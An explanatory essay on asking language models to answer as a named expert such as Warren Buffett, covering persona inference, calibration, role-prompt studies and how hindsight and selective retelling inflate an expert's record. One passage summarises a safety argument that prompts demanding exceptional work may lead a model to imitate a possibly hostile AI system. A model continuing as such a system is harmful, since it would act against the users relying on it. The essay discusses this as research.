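# Asking a language model to answer as a famous expert whose record was shaped by hindsight

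## What a language model does when it answers as a named expert

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Users often start by telling it whom to answer as. In a named-expert prompt, the user asks the model to answer as a particular real person, such as "You are Warren Buffett. Will this company beat the market over the next five years?" Buffett is the American investor who built the holding company Berkshire Hathaway, and the user presumably wants his judgement.

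When a language model answers as Warren Buffett, it can draw only on the text by and about him in its training data. That text may include shareholder letters, interviews, biographies, and many posts by people explaining what Buffett would do. Parts of this record are very good evidence of how he thinks and parts are folklore, and other people wrote much of it once they knew how his investments had turned out. It is unclear how much of his judgement, if any, is reflected in the model's answers.

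In *GuruAgents*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a prompt that opens "You are Warren Buffett, investor and business owner". The prompt also includes some of his maxims (stay within your circle of competence, think like an owner), a note on tone, and a long scoring formula with fixed weights for measures such as return on equity, interest coverage and profit margin. The resulting portfolio of NASDAQ-100 shares reportedly grew 42.2% a year from late 2023 to mid-2025, compared with 26.3% for the S&P 500.

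The 42.2% figure is probably an error. The same table gives the Buffett portfolio a lower average return than the NASDAQ-100 index (26.0% against 28.3% a year, before compounding), and at the reported volatility an average of 26.0% compounds to roughly 27.5%. All five of the study's investor portfolios show the same mismatch, a factor of about 365/252 in the logarithm of growth. A year has 365 calendar days and about 252 trading days, so the most likely cause is a mistake in annualising. At 27.5%, the Buffett portfolio would have narrowly beaten the S&P 500 and trailed the index its shares were chosen from. Even if the 42.2% were correct, it would not show what the name contributed, because Kim and colleagues did not test the same formula without Buffett.

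### From predicting text to speaking as someone

Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous body of text, cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives the start of a document and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that did come next a little more probable. The penalty at each step is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so it is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The procedure repeats this over all the text without checking whether the documents are true.

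From here on, "predictor" means a language model viewed as a system trained to continue text as its training documents would. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes the ideal case, in which, with enough representative data and complete training, the model's distribution over next utterances approaches the distribution of what people actually wrote in that context.

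Predicting how a text continues can require knowledge of its subject or author. In the essay *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, point out that continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 requires an understanding of multiplication, and that continuing a speech by Barack Obama requires some model of him.

Conditioning a language model means choosing the text that comes before its answer, so that it continues a particular kind of document. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares the process that gathers training data to a camera pointed at the world. The model predicts what the camera would show, and a prompt can supply only things the camera could have seen, which the paper calls an observation conditional. The prompt "You are Warren Buffett" therefore gives the model the observation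 that somebody wrote those four words, not the fact that Buffett is speaking. Buffett has no reason to open a letter that way, but people setting up a chatbot or a game do. A page laid out like a Berkshire annual letter would be a different observation and might lead to a different continuation. The paper raises the same difficulty about newspapers. One would like to condition on an article appearing at the *New York Times* web address, which is stronger evidence of its source than the newspaper's name in the text, but even the address could be fake.

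A persona is the speaker as whom a model's output is written, whether a prompt or further training sets it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes what makes a persona worth inferring: traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents, so that a guess about the speaker makes the next sentence easier to predict. A prompt seldom settles on a single speaker, though. If *s* stands for a possible speaker, the predictor's answer is in effect a weighted average:

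$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_s P(s \mid \text{prompt}) \times P(\text{answer} \mid s, \text{prompt})$$

In an invented example, the Buffett prompt puts a weight of 0.3 on Buffett himself and 0.7 on people imitating him. If text by Buffett would continue with "yes, it will beat the market" 20% of the time, and text by the imitators 60% of the time, the model produces "yes" with probability 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.48, 0.42 of which comes from the imitators.

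*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) describes a chatbot as more like an improvising performer than an actor with a script, because it keeps a distribution of characters that fit the conversation so far, and each new token narrows it. Two runs of the same prompt can therefore produce rather different versions of Buffett. The sum over speakers is also a simplification. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that a capable model simulates only an author, since what people write depends on their surroundings, which here include the company and its accounts.

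### Pretrained models and assistant models

A pretrained model, also called a base model, has had no training beyond pretraining. It may continue a question with an answer, five more questions, or a forum argument. The chatbots that most people use are assistant models, which developers have trained further on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", reinforcing helpful and accurate replies and discouraging the rest. Marks and colleagues hold that this post-training refines one persona, the Assistant, from the many that pretraining made available. They are unsure how complete that account is, and Hubinger and colleagues were unsure whether models trained on human feedback can still be understood as predictors.

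A name may affect a pretrained model and an assistant model differently. For a pretrained model, "Warren Buffett" is one more piece of context that changes how probable each possible speaker is. An assistant model already has a persona, so the result may be closer to the Assistant doing an impression of Buffett.

In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues prompted three open models to take on 275 roles, from lawyer to ghost. When asked to be a lawyer, a researcher or another role close to the Assistant, the models typically adopted the role but still described themselves as AI. The team also compared the models' internal activations across roles and found one main dimension of variation, with fantastical characters at one end and the Assistant at the other. In Google's Gemma 2, the roles nearest the Assistant end included analyst, researcher and forecaster, which are much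 like the roles people ask for when they want expert advice. The pretrained version of Gemma 2 showed nearly the same dimensions, but the team had it process text written by the assistant version, which must account for some of the similarity.

It is less clear how post-training changes a persona's influence on a model. According to *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, post-training removes a pretrained model's natural flexibility to take on whatever personality the context suggests. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, found what looks like the opposite. They compared seven pairs of small open models, before and after post-training, by changing one persona attribute at a time, such as age or risk tolerance, and measuring how far the model's preference between two answers shifted. The average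 shift after post-training was 0.76 to 4.96 times as large as before, depending on the pair. In OLMo-3, post-training amplified the effect for 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but the effect of gender shrank in every task. Perhaps post-training makes a model worse at picking up a persona from hints but better at following an explicit instruction to adopt one. That would reconcile the two findings, but neither work tested it.

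A model that responds more strongly to a persona does not necessarily imitate the person more faithfully. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested models on transcripts of behavioural experiments with 208,021 participants. Post-training made the models worse at predicting what people did. Adding details such as a participant's age, nationality and education to the prompt changed the prediction of that person's responses by at most 0.02 standard deviations in either direction. Those participants were not famous, so without a test we should not expect the same result for someone like Buffett, who has a large written record.

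### Four quantities to keep apart

People often confuse four different numbers when they argue about expert prompts. The last column gives invented figures for an expert who made 100 predictions.

| Quantity | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| True hit rate | Share of all the expert's predictions that came true | 55 of 100, or 55% |
| Recorded hit rate | Share that came true among the predictions that later text retells | 30 of 35, or 86% |
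| The model's accuracy as the expert | Share of the model's own answers, given in the expert's name, that are right | 57% |
| Stated confidence | The probability the model attaches to those answers | 85% |

The first two numbers describe the expert and what others wrote about the expert, while the last two describe the language model. Neither of the last two is guaranteed to match any number above it.

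Buffett himself has pointed out the gap between the first two. The Rational Walk's *Warren Buffett's 2022 Letter to Shareholders* (2023), a commentary by a long-time Berkshire shareholder, quotes him as rating most of his capital-allocation decisions over 58 years "no better than so-so", with luck rescuing some of the bad ones. Kitco (2023) reported that he credited Berkshire's results to about a dozen "truly good" decisions. It also reported that Berkshire gained 3,787,464% from 1965 to 2022, against 24,708% for the S&P 500 with dividends.

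Those figures also show that an investor can be wrong often and still grow very rich if a few holdings multiply many times over. Buffett's skill may lie largely in what he did with those few. The question "Will this company beat the market?" has a yes-or-no answer, so it draws on his hit rate, the part of his record that he rates lowest. He is also wary of such questions; the prompt in *GuruAgents* includes the maxim to ignore short-term market predictions.

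### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events an 80% chance, about 80% of them happen. A forecaster is overconfident when their stated confidence is higher than their accuracy. The Brier score combines accuracy and confidence in one number. It is the average squared difference between the probability given to each event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25.

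Suppose a model answering as Buffett names five companies that will beat the market, with 80% confidence in each, and four of them do. Each success contributes (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the failure contributes (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, so the Brier score, where lower is better, is (0.16 + 0.64) / 5 = 0.16. If the persona's confidence rises to 95% for the same five companies, the score worsens to about 0.18. If its confidence stays at 80% and only three of the five succeed, the score is 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by giving each company 50%.

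Assistant models tend to be overconfident even before they are asked to answer as an expert. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares pretrained and assistant versions of six open models on multiple-choice questions from 57 disciplines. Instruction training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, but it also widened the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 13.1 points. The usual chat format widened the gap by another 2.7 points. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 ended up answering 58% of the questions correctly with a gap of 42 points, so its average confidence was close to 100%.

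The team also showed models the same answer twice, once as the model's own reply and once as the user's suggestion. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher for the model's own reply, depending on how the team asked for the confidence rating. An answer in Buffett's name is normally part of the model's own reply, so it would probably get the same increase, though the team did not test personas.

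Not all further training harms calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral-7B, a small model. The pretrained version and the version trained on example instructions were fairly well calibrated, but the version trained further on preferences between answers was significantly worse. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) repeats the observation that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can only help a model's score.

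### What one asks, and whom one names

The multiple-choice questions in these tests, such as "How large was Berkshire's insurance float at the end of 2022?" ($164 billion), have checkable answers that existed when developers collected the training text. A persona could help only by bringing out something the model had already learned. A forecast, by contrast, concerns something that had not happened by the model's training cutoff, the date after which it has seen no text. A model asked to "predict" the best share of 2015 may recall the answer, using hindsight rather than judgement. Kim and colleagues therefore started their test period after GPT-4o's cutoff.

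A generic-expert prompt names a kind of expert, such as "a physics expert" or "a superforecaster" (a person with an unusually good measured record of forecasting). In the sum above, it spreads the weight over many speakers, while a named-expert prompt concentrates it on one person's written record, including whatever that record exaggerates. *FundaPod* (2026), a system for investment research, produces one memo with a generic persona and another with a Buffett package, which includes an eight-question filter for companies and four criteria for selling. A difference between the two memos may therefore come from the name or from the checklist, and most comparisons of this kind have the same problem.

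There are three main views of how naming an expert changes a language model's answer. The first is that the name steers the model toward what a very able person would have written, so it answers better than it would if asked a plain question. The second is that the model imitates the expert's reputation, which preserves the successes and leaves out most of the failures. The third is that the name changes the vocabulary, tone and choice of arguments but leaves accuracy about the same.

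## The view that naming an expert draws out better answers

The case for naming an expert is that, to predict text well, a language model has to infer who is writing. If the text so far looks like the work of a very capable person, the most probable continuation is work of the same quality.

### Inferring the author from the text

Hubinger and colleagues describe conditioning as backward inference. The model estimates which state of the world most probably produced an observation, then predicts what else that state would produce. In their example, learning that somebody will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow strongly implies that the treasure was already there yesterday. Likewise, half a page of careful proof implies that its writer is a competent mathematician, who will probably get the next line right too.

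A small experiment in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) shows that a model can learn to infer what kind of author is writing just by being trained to predict text. The experiment trained a small neural network to predict 10,000 short documents from an invented encyclopedia with three types of contributor, each of whom wrote only what fit their own beliefs. The network's internal state came to encode which type was writing, and the researcher could then steer the network to write as a chosen type. Three types with fixed beliefs are presumably much easier to tell apart than good and bad stock analysts.

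How much this inference helps depends on how well the prompt separates skilled writers from the rest. Suppose that 10% of the people who write about some subject are skilled and right 80% of the time, while the others are right 50% of the time. With no clue about the author, a faithful predictor is right 53% of the time. Now suppose the prompt contains a careful analysis of a kind that 60% of the skilled writers produce and only 5% of the others. By Bayes' rule,

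$$P(\text{skilled} \mid \text{analysis}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.1}{0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 0.9} \approx 0.57$$

and the predictor's accuracy rises to 67%. If the prompt contains only the word "expert", which 20% of the skilled writers and 15% of the others apply to themselves, accuracy rises to just 54%. Anyone can type a famous name, so by this reasoning a name should help less than a sample of the expert's work.

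Hubinger and colleagues tried something similar on a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They gave it the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), and the model answered that no single solution exists. When they put "ARC Technical Report" (ARC is the Alignment Research Center) in front of the heading, the model wrote the introduction to a report that supposedly contained a full solution. The introduction is vague, and the team points out that nobody can tell whether it was the model's best attempt. The label got the model to attempt the task, but the result doesn't show that it improved the model's research.

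### Why predict people, and how good the answers could get

Hubinger and colleagues want models to predict people rather than AI systems, mainly for safety. An exceptionally strong chess game would almost certainly have come from human players in 1990 and from a computer by 2022. As AI improves, a prompt that calls for outstanding work therefore makes it more likely that the model will continue as another AI system would, and that system might be hostile. This can be dangerous even if the model is not superintelligent, just as it would be unsafe to trust a human adviser who was doing his best to imitate a malign superintelligence.

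Naming an expert is one way to keep the model predicting a person. The team comes closest to discussing a named-expert prompt in an aside about running a company on simulated interviews with Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft. They worry that the simulated Gates would realize from the questions that somebody was running a company on his answers, and might then behave unpredictably. They suggest choosing situations that could plausibly occur. For a Buffett prompt, this probably means asking questions that a shareholder or journalist might have asked him.

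They also expect that predicting people can at best draw out what some group of highly capable people could do under perfect conditions over, say, five years, which they call the "max human" level. The limit for one named expert is lower, because it is that person's own ability. A model that plays chess better than a particular grandmaster would have to play worse to continue his games faithfully. Naming an expert therefore makes most sense on subjects where the model's ordinary answers are worse than the expert's, and there are fewer of these as models improve.

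### Why a name might beat a job title

*Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) describes this idea as using a "memetic proxy", a well-known figure or situation that stands in for a long description. Reynolds and McDonell suggest putting a moral question to Mahatma Gandhi or the novelist Ayn Rand, since each name brings assumptions that might take paragraphs to spell out.

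Buffett's name likewise specifies the field (whole businesses rather than currencies), the method (estimate what a company is worth, then hold it for years), the standard of evidence and the style. "An investment expert" leaves all of these open, since it could mean a fund manager, an academic or someone who sells newsletters. A user could write out Buffett's method instead, but a list of instructions can go wrong in ways that naming a familiar figure does not. Reynolds and McDonell give the example of telling a model to be thorough, explain things simply and point out the user's mistakes, which may produce a comic dialogue in which the user is always wrong. They expect a scene between a teacher and a student to work more reliably.

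The only measurements in "Prompt Programming for Large Language Models: Beyond the Few-Shot Paradigm" give this view limited support. They cover French-to-English translation by two versions of GPT-3, scored with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation (higher is better). On the smaller version, a reproduction of OpenAI's original prompt scored 15.9, and a prompt in which a "masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase" scored 26.5. But a prompt with only the labels "French:" and "English:" scored 23.5, and on the larger version it slightly beat the masterful translator prompt, 33.3 to 32.9. Most of the improvement seems to have come from making the prompt look like a translation.

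### Tests of role prompts

Reynolds and McDonell wrote in 2021 that people mostly shared such techniques on blogs and social media. In 2023, researchers at Nankai University and Lenovo published *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, which they believed was the first systematic study of role-play on reasoning problems. For mathematics, they told GPT-3.5 that it was an excellent teacher who always taught problems correctly. They sampled several replies in which the model accepted the role, chose the best one, and put that exchange before every question. The model scored higher with role prompts than with plain questions on 10 of 12 benchmarks. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, accuracy rose from 53.5% to 63.8%.

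The role added an average of 41 percentage points on the three tasks where GPT-3.5 did not write out its reasoning when asked a plain question, and about 3 points on the other nine, where it already reasoned step by step. The researchers conclude that a role acts as an implicit trigger for step-by-step reasoning. This fits Hubinger and colleagues' view that asking for steps both makes a good reasoner a more probable author of the text and splits the problem into easier predictions. A model that reasons at length without being told to would gain little from such a trigger.

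One of the roles was a coin that always knows which way up it is. The researchers used it for puzzles about whether a coin ends up heads after several people have flipped it or left it alone, and accuracy rose from 55.2% to 89.4%. Coins don't write, so the model cannot have been imitating a skilled author. The role probably helped by making it clear what the model had to keep track of.

In the newest large test, *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models roles such as "expert mathematician" on seven benchmarks. The role prompts beat the stronger of two plain prompts in about two-thirds of cases. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they reported only the best role prompt for each model and benchmark. Most of the models had six role prompts (two roles, each in three positions) and two plain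 ones. If all eight prompts were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best of the eight would be a role prompt 75% of the time.

Their largest gain is also doubtful. On AQuA, Google's Gemma 3 12B went from 23.2% with a plain prompt to 67.3%. The first score is close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options, yet the same model got 85% on a set of school mathematics problems with the same kind of prompt. The scoring program took the first suitable letter in a reply as the answer, and I would guess it misread many replies to the plain prompt.

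A test of the word "amateur" gives cleaner evidence, because neither of the prompts it compares was picked for its score. On six models and three benchmarks, Khan and colleagues took their best role prompt and either deleted the word "expert" or replaced it with "amateur". The "amateur" version scored lower than the version with the word deleted in 17 of 18 comparisons. So models seem to adjust the quality of their answers to the speaker that a prompt describes. But making answers worse this way is easier than making them better, and none of these tests named a real person.

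### Simulating real forecasters

*Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Hansen, Horton and colleagues, 2025) did use real people. The survey has asked economists for forecasts of the US economy every quarter since 1968, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, which now runs it, publishes the names of most participants. The team looked up their degrees, employers, job titles and countries of origin, then gave GPT-4o mini each forecaster's name and background, along with the economic data available at the time and the panel's median forecasts from the previous quarter. The model forecast the current quarter and the next four for every survey from 1999 to 2023.

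The team then removed parts of the prompt and compared the errors with those from the full prompt. The table shows the average error ratio over 22 economic series, where 1 means no change and higher values mean larger errors.

| Left out of the prompt | Current quarter | Four quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster's name and background | 1.14 | 1.06 |
| Name, background and current data | 1.31 | 1.06 |
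| Name, background, current data and past forecasts | 8.88 | 2.52 |

Removing the personas raised errors by 14% for the current quarter and 6% for a year ahead. These figures probably overstate the effect because they include real consumer spending. The simulated panel's current-quarter error on that series was 15 times the human panel's, so something had clearly gone wrong. Without that series, the increases are about 11% and 3%. In 39 of the 44 comparisons, the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

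The gain may also not have come from the names. The personas turned one prompt into several dozen different ones, and the median of varied forecasts is often more accurate than the median of similar ones. Hansen and colleagues report that their main conclusions held when they used short biographies that left out the forecaster's name. Their explanation is that personal details help the model reproduce each forecaster's systematic biases, which would make the forecasts more lifelike but not obviously more accurate.

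Nobody knows whether the gain holds for quarters after the model's training cutoff. GPT-4o mini's knowledge ends in October 2023, so it may have read about the outcome of nearly every quarter in the main test. The team also tested the four quarters of 2024, but reported only how the full simulated panel compared with the human one, not how the model did without personas. In forecasts one quarter ahead, the simulated panel had the lower error on 16 of the 22 series in 1999–2023 but on only 7 of 22 in 2024. Four quarters are too few to settle much, but the reversal is what one would expect if hindsight had helped in the earlier years. The team's evidence against this is that the model did very badly when they asked it to recall past figures directly, but a model could know that a recession followed the autumn of 2008 without remembering the GDP figures.

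Other forecasting studies have mixed results. In *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs* (2025), prompts that combined two personas produced lower average error than prompts with one. *Prompting for Policy* (2025), a euro-area counterpart to the US simulation, found no measurable gain from personas.

### Can a prompt supply skill that a model lacks?

The main objection to this view is that a model can only use what it has learned. If it cannot value an insurance company, the words "You are Warren Buffett" will not teach it how. Hubinger and colleagues accept this and say their approach requires the model to have the capability already.

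Supporters of this view can reply that a model's ordinary answers may not show everything it can do. GPT-3's translations scored about eight BLEU points higher when the prompt used just two labels and a colon. In the role-play study, GPT-3.5's accuracy at joining the last letters of several words rose from 23.8% to 84.2% with no further training. Both models already had the skill, but the plain prompt failed to draw it out. This is a good reply, and the dispute then depends on how much skill a given model leaves unused. Post-training pushes assistant models towards accurate, helpful answers by default, so they probably leave less unused than GPT-3 did.

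Hubinger and colleagues suggest trying a series of increasingly demanding prompts and stopping when the results stop improving. Someone who wants Buffett's judgement could compare a plain question, a prompt that asks for a generic expert, one that names Buffett and one that includes his own writing, testing each on events after the model's training cutoff.

The reply works better for some skills than for others. Mathematicians write down the steps of a proof, so a model that learns to predict proofs has to learn a good deal of mathematics. Investors and forecasters may leave out much of what guided them. In Hansen and colleagues' theory, human forecasters use both observable data and things that are hard to record, such as private insights, rules of thumb and intuition. A language model has no direct access to the second kind, but past human forecasts reflect some of it. That would explain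 why removing those forecasts did so much more damage than removing the descriptions of the people who made them. If the same holds for Buffett, his assessments of similar companies should help far more in a prompt than his name.

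## The view that naming an expert draws out a reputation with its misses left out

A language model can be good at inferring who is writing and still give a misleading picture of Warren Buffett. If his name leads the model to imitate the investor described in biographies, who saw value where others didn't and seldom doubted it, its answers will sound more confident than his record justifies.

The full argument has four steps:

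1. Of all the people who make predictions, the lucky and the bold are the most likely to become famous.
2. Later writers retell a famous person's hits more often than the misses.
3. When they retell a hit, they tend to drop the doubts that the person had at the time.
4. A predictor trained on these retellings writes the person as someone who is usually right and sounds certain.

The argument's claims about fame come from research on forecasting, and its claim about lost doubts comes from psychology experiments that began in the 1970s. Its claim about language models is mostly an inference from how developers train them.

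### Luck and boldness

Suppose 1,000 people each guess the outcomes of ten events, each as uncertain as a coin toss. One person's chance of getting all ten right is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so on average about one person will have a perfect record and about 11 will get nine or ten right. None of them has any skill, but a journalist who interviews the person with the perfect record will hear of ten correct predictions in a row, probably with a good reason for each.

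The argument still works if some people have skill. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 are right 60% of the time. Each of them gets all ten right with probability 0.6¹⁰, about 0.6%, so on average they produce 0.60 perfect records and the 900 guessers produce 0.88. Someone with a perfect record is then skilled with probability 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.88), or about 41%, compared with 10% for a person picked at random. The record is therefore evidence of skill, and it makes sense to prefer a famous forecaster to a random one. But the expected accuracy of someone with a perfect record is only 54% on the next event.

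Boldness has a similar effect. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who scored experts' political predictions for two decades, told WNYC Studios that people who explain everything by one big idea make more than their share of the most far-sighted predictions, although they are right less often on average. A forecaster who predicts 20 dramatic events, each with an independent 10% chance of happening, has an 88% chance of being right at least once, and that one success may make the forecaster famous. A cautious colleague who says each time that the event probably won't happen will be right about 18 times out of 20, but few people will want to read about those predictions.

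### Which predictions writers retell

In the same interview, Tetlock gives the example of Winston Churchill. People remember Churchill for warning about Nazi Germany as early as 1933, but they tend to forget how wrong he was about India. He opposed Indian self-government and once compared Gandhi to Hitler.

One example cannot tell us how much more often writers retell hits than misses, but simple arithmetic shows why the difference matters. Suppose an expert makes 100 specific calls, such as "this bank will fail within a year", and 40 of them come true. Later writers retell 90% of the hits and 15% of the misses, which gives 36 hits and 9 misses. The recorded hit rate is 36 / 45 = 80%, twice the true hit rate. In general, if *H* is the true hit rate, *R* the recorded hit rate, and *a* and *b* the shares of hits and misses that writers retell, then

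$$\frac{R}{1-R} = \frac{H}{1-H} \times \frac{a}{b}$$

The recorded odds of a hit equal the true odds times the ratio of the retelling rate for hits to the rate for misses. In the example, true odds of 2 to 3 times a ratio of 6 give odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. The total amount of retelling doesn't affect the result, which would be the same if writers retold only 9% of the hits and 1.5% of the misses.

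The table shows the recorded hit rates of three experts when writers retell hits more and more often than misses.

| True hit rate | Equally often | 2 times as often | 6 times as often | 20 times as often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 33% | 60% | 83% |
| 40% | 40% | 57% | 80% | 93% |
| 60% | 60% | 75% | 90% | 97% |

Selective retelling makes every expert look better and makes good experts harder to tell from bad ones. The expert in the bottom row is right three times as often as the one in the top row, but their records look much alike in the last column.

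For a language model, the number of retellings matters too. Suppose writers mention every hit and every miss, but each hit appears in 50 passages and each miss in two. The 40 hits then fill 2,000 passages and the 60 misses fill 120, so 94% of the passages about this expert's predictions describe ones that came true. The formula still works if *a* and *b* stand for the average number of passages per hit and per miss.

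All these retelling rates are invented. Estimating them for a real expert would require a complete list of the expert's predictions, written down before the outcomes, and a count of how often later text mentions each one. Misses can also be retold more often than hits. The economist Irving Fisher is now famous partly for saying, shortly before the crash of 1929, that share prices had reached a permanently high plateau. But users who want good judgement rarely pick people who are famous for being wrong, so for the names that appear in prompts, hits are probably retold more often than misses.

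### How retelling removes doubt

Anyone who retells an old prediction knows how it turned out. Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to remember it as more foreseeable than it was, and their own forecasts as closer to it than they were. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reported three experiments with students in Israel. In the first, the students read 150-word accounts of real events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some read only the account. Others also read a final sentence that presented one of four possible outcomes as the true one, whether or not it was. All of them then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the account.

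Learning an outcome raised the average probability people gave it in all 24 comparisons. Among English-speaking students, those who hadn't read an outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Across all comparisons, the average increase was 10.8 percentage points, which roughly doubled the odds. The increase, measured in odds, was larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely. If the same holds for retold predictions, those that seemed unlikely when they were made would gain the most.

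The outcome that students read also changed which facts they considered important. The account mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Hebrew-speaking students rated this fact's relevance at 5.8 out of 7 if they had read that the British won, 4.1 if they had read that the Gurkhas won, and 4.3 if they had read no outcome. A biographer who knows that a forecast came true may select the expert's reasons in the same way.

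Fischhoff's other two experiments are closer to what a biographer does. In one, students asked to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome gave the reported outcome 9.2 points more than students who did not know it. In the other, students guessed the answers of other students who had not known the outcome, and the gap was 8.7 points. Neither gap was reliably smaller than the original 10.8. The students seem to have been unable to set aside what they knew, even when estimating someone else's opinion.

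But hindsight bias of this kind doesn't favour famous people. The students credited other students in general with foresight, so a writer with the same bias might conclude that everybody saw the crash coming, which would make the expert's warning look less impressive. Hindsight can explain why doubt disappears from a retold prediction, but not why writers choose the predictions that came true.

Hindsight can turn a miss into a hit in the expert's own memory. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked students to estimate the probabilities of 15 possible outcomes of Richard Nixon's 1972 visit to China and 15 of his visit to the Soviet Union. Between two weeks and several months after a visit, they asked the same students to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students generally remembered giving higher probabilities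 than they actually had. The bias was more common after three to six months (84% of students) than after two weeks (67%).

For events that students believed had happened, the fitted line was

$$\text{remembered probability} = 54 + 0.37 \times \text{original probability}$$

in percent. According to this line, a student who gave an event a 20% chance, and was therefore surprised by it, would later remember having said about 61%. For events that students believed had not happened, the line was 7 + 0.63 times the original figure, so a failed forecast of 70% would shrink to 51%. The 61% is a rough figure, because the line was fitted to medians and some of those came from five or fewer judgments. The effect for events that did not happen was also weak, since only 57% of students showed it, which could easily be chance. And students have little reason to remember numbers they wrote on a questionnaire,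 whereas anyone can look up a published forecast. The memory effect should matter most for what experts said in conversation or thought without writing it down.

Later evidence suggests that hindsight bias is real but modest. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an atlas of replication studies, lists three replications of Fischhoff's paper. It records two as failures and one as successful, a 2021 study with 890 participants that found a gap of 0.60 standard deviations. Even the effect Fischhoff found, a doubling of the odds, would only raise a probability of 40% to 57%. Reaching 80% would take six times the odds, so the argument has to rest mostly on selective retelling.

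Hindsight bias can also pass from one writer to the next. Von der Beck (2018), in *I knew it all along*, found that more biased writers produced more biased articles, and that reading a biased article could increase a reader's own bias. A reader who then writes about the same event may pass the bias on. However, von der Beck also describes an earlier comparison of versions of Wikipedia articles about the same event, which found hindsight bias in only a few articles, all of them about disasters. Wikipedia's rules requiring neutrality and checkable sources may help limit the bias. But many forecasters owe their fame to something like a disaster, such as a crash or a war, so what is written about them may be distorted too.

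### What a predictor learns from the retellings

*Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) makes a similar point about survivorship bias, the error of studying only the companies that survived. If the pretraining text is mostly about large, well-known survivors, a model's associations come close to the distribution of features among companies that survived. A user who asks about companies in general then gets an answer about survivors.

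The same reasoning applies to an expert's predictions, with "was retold" in place of "survived". The user wants the probability that a prediction by this expert comes true, which is 40% in the example, but the text supports an estimate of the probability that a retold prediction came true, which is 80%.

Training would not correct a model for reproducing the 80%. Suppose the model has to predict how a passage about one of the expert's old predictions ends. If it gives 80% probability to "and so it turned out", that ending will be correct in 80% of such passages, so the model is well calibrated to the documents. Its Brier score on them is 0.16 (lower is better). The training penalty depends only on the words that come next, so nothing pushes the model towards 40%.

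The trouble comes when a user asks the persona for new predictions. If a forecaster gives probability *q* to events that happen with frequency *p*, the expected Brier score is

$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The first term is unavoidable, and the second is the penalty for stating the wrong probability. Saying 80% and being right 40% of the time scores 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.40, while saying 40% would score 0.24. The persona does much worse than even a forecaster who knows nothing and always says 50%, who scores 0.25.

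This is the least certain part of the argument, because the model learned the 80% from stories that include the outcome, while the outcome of a new question is unknown. Retellings do teach the model to write this expert's predictions without hedges and to associate the expert's claims with being right. Both habits would plausibly carry over to a new question, but perhaps only partly, or the model might write confident prose and then give a cautious number.

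Questions about past events cause a further problem, because a model that has read about the outcome may be no better than Fischhoff's students at setting it aside. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026) uses model-written forecasts to examine why forecasters missed the inflation of 2021. It compares a senior and a junior forecaster persona and shows that, under a stated assumption, the effect of knowing the outcome cancels out of the difference between them. That is harder to assume for a famous name. An article explaining that inflation rose may also name the economist who predicted it, so the name itself could lead the model to recall the outcome.

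### Why a persona might sound too sure

A curated record is only one of the reasons why an expert persona might be overconfident.

An overconfident model may be accurately imitating an overconfident expert. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that when political experts were 90% confident, they were right about 70% of the time. A model that copied both their confidence and their accuracy would have a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as always saying 50%. If it had the same knowledge but stated 70%, it would score 0.21. A model that imitates the expert's overconfidence has done what the prompt asked, and the user can correct for it by choosing a better-calibrated expert or discounting the stated probability.

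A persona based on a curated record will sound too sure, even if the expert was cautious and well calibrated, because the people who wrote about the expert left out the misses and the doubts. This effect should be larger when most of the model's training text about an expert was written by others, and larger still for experts with one celebrated prediction.

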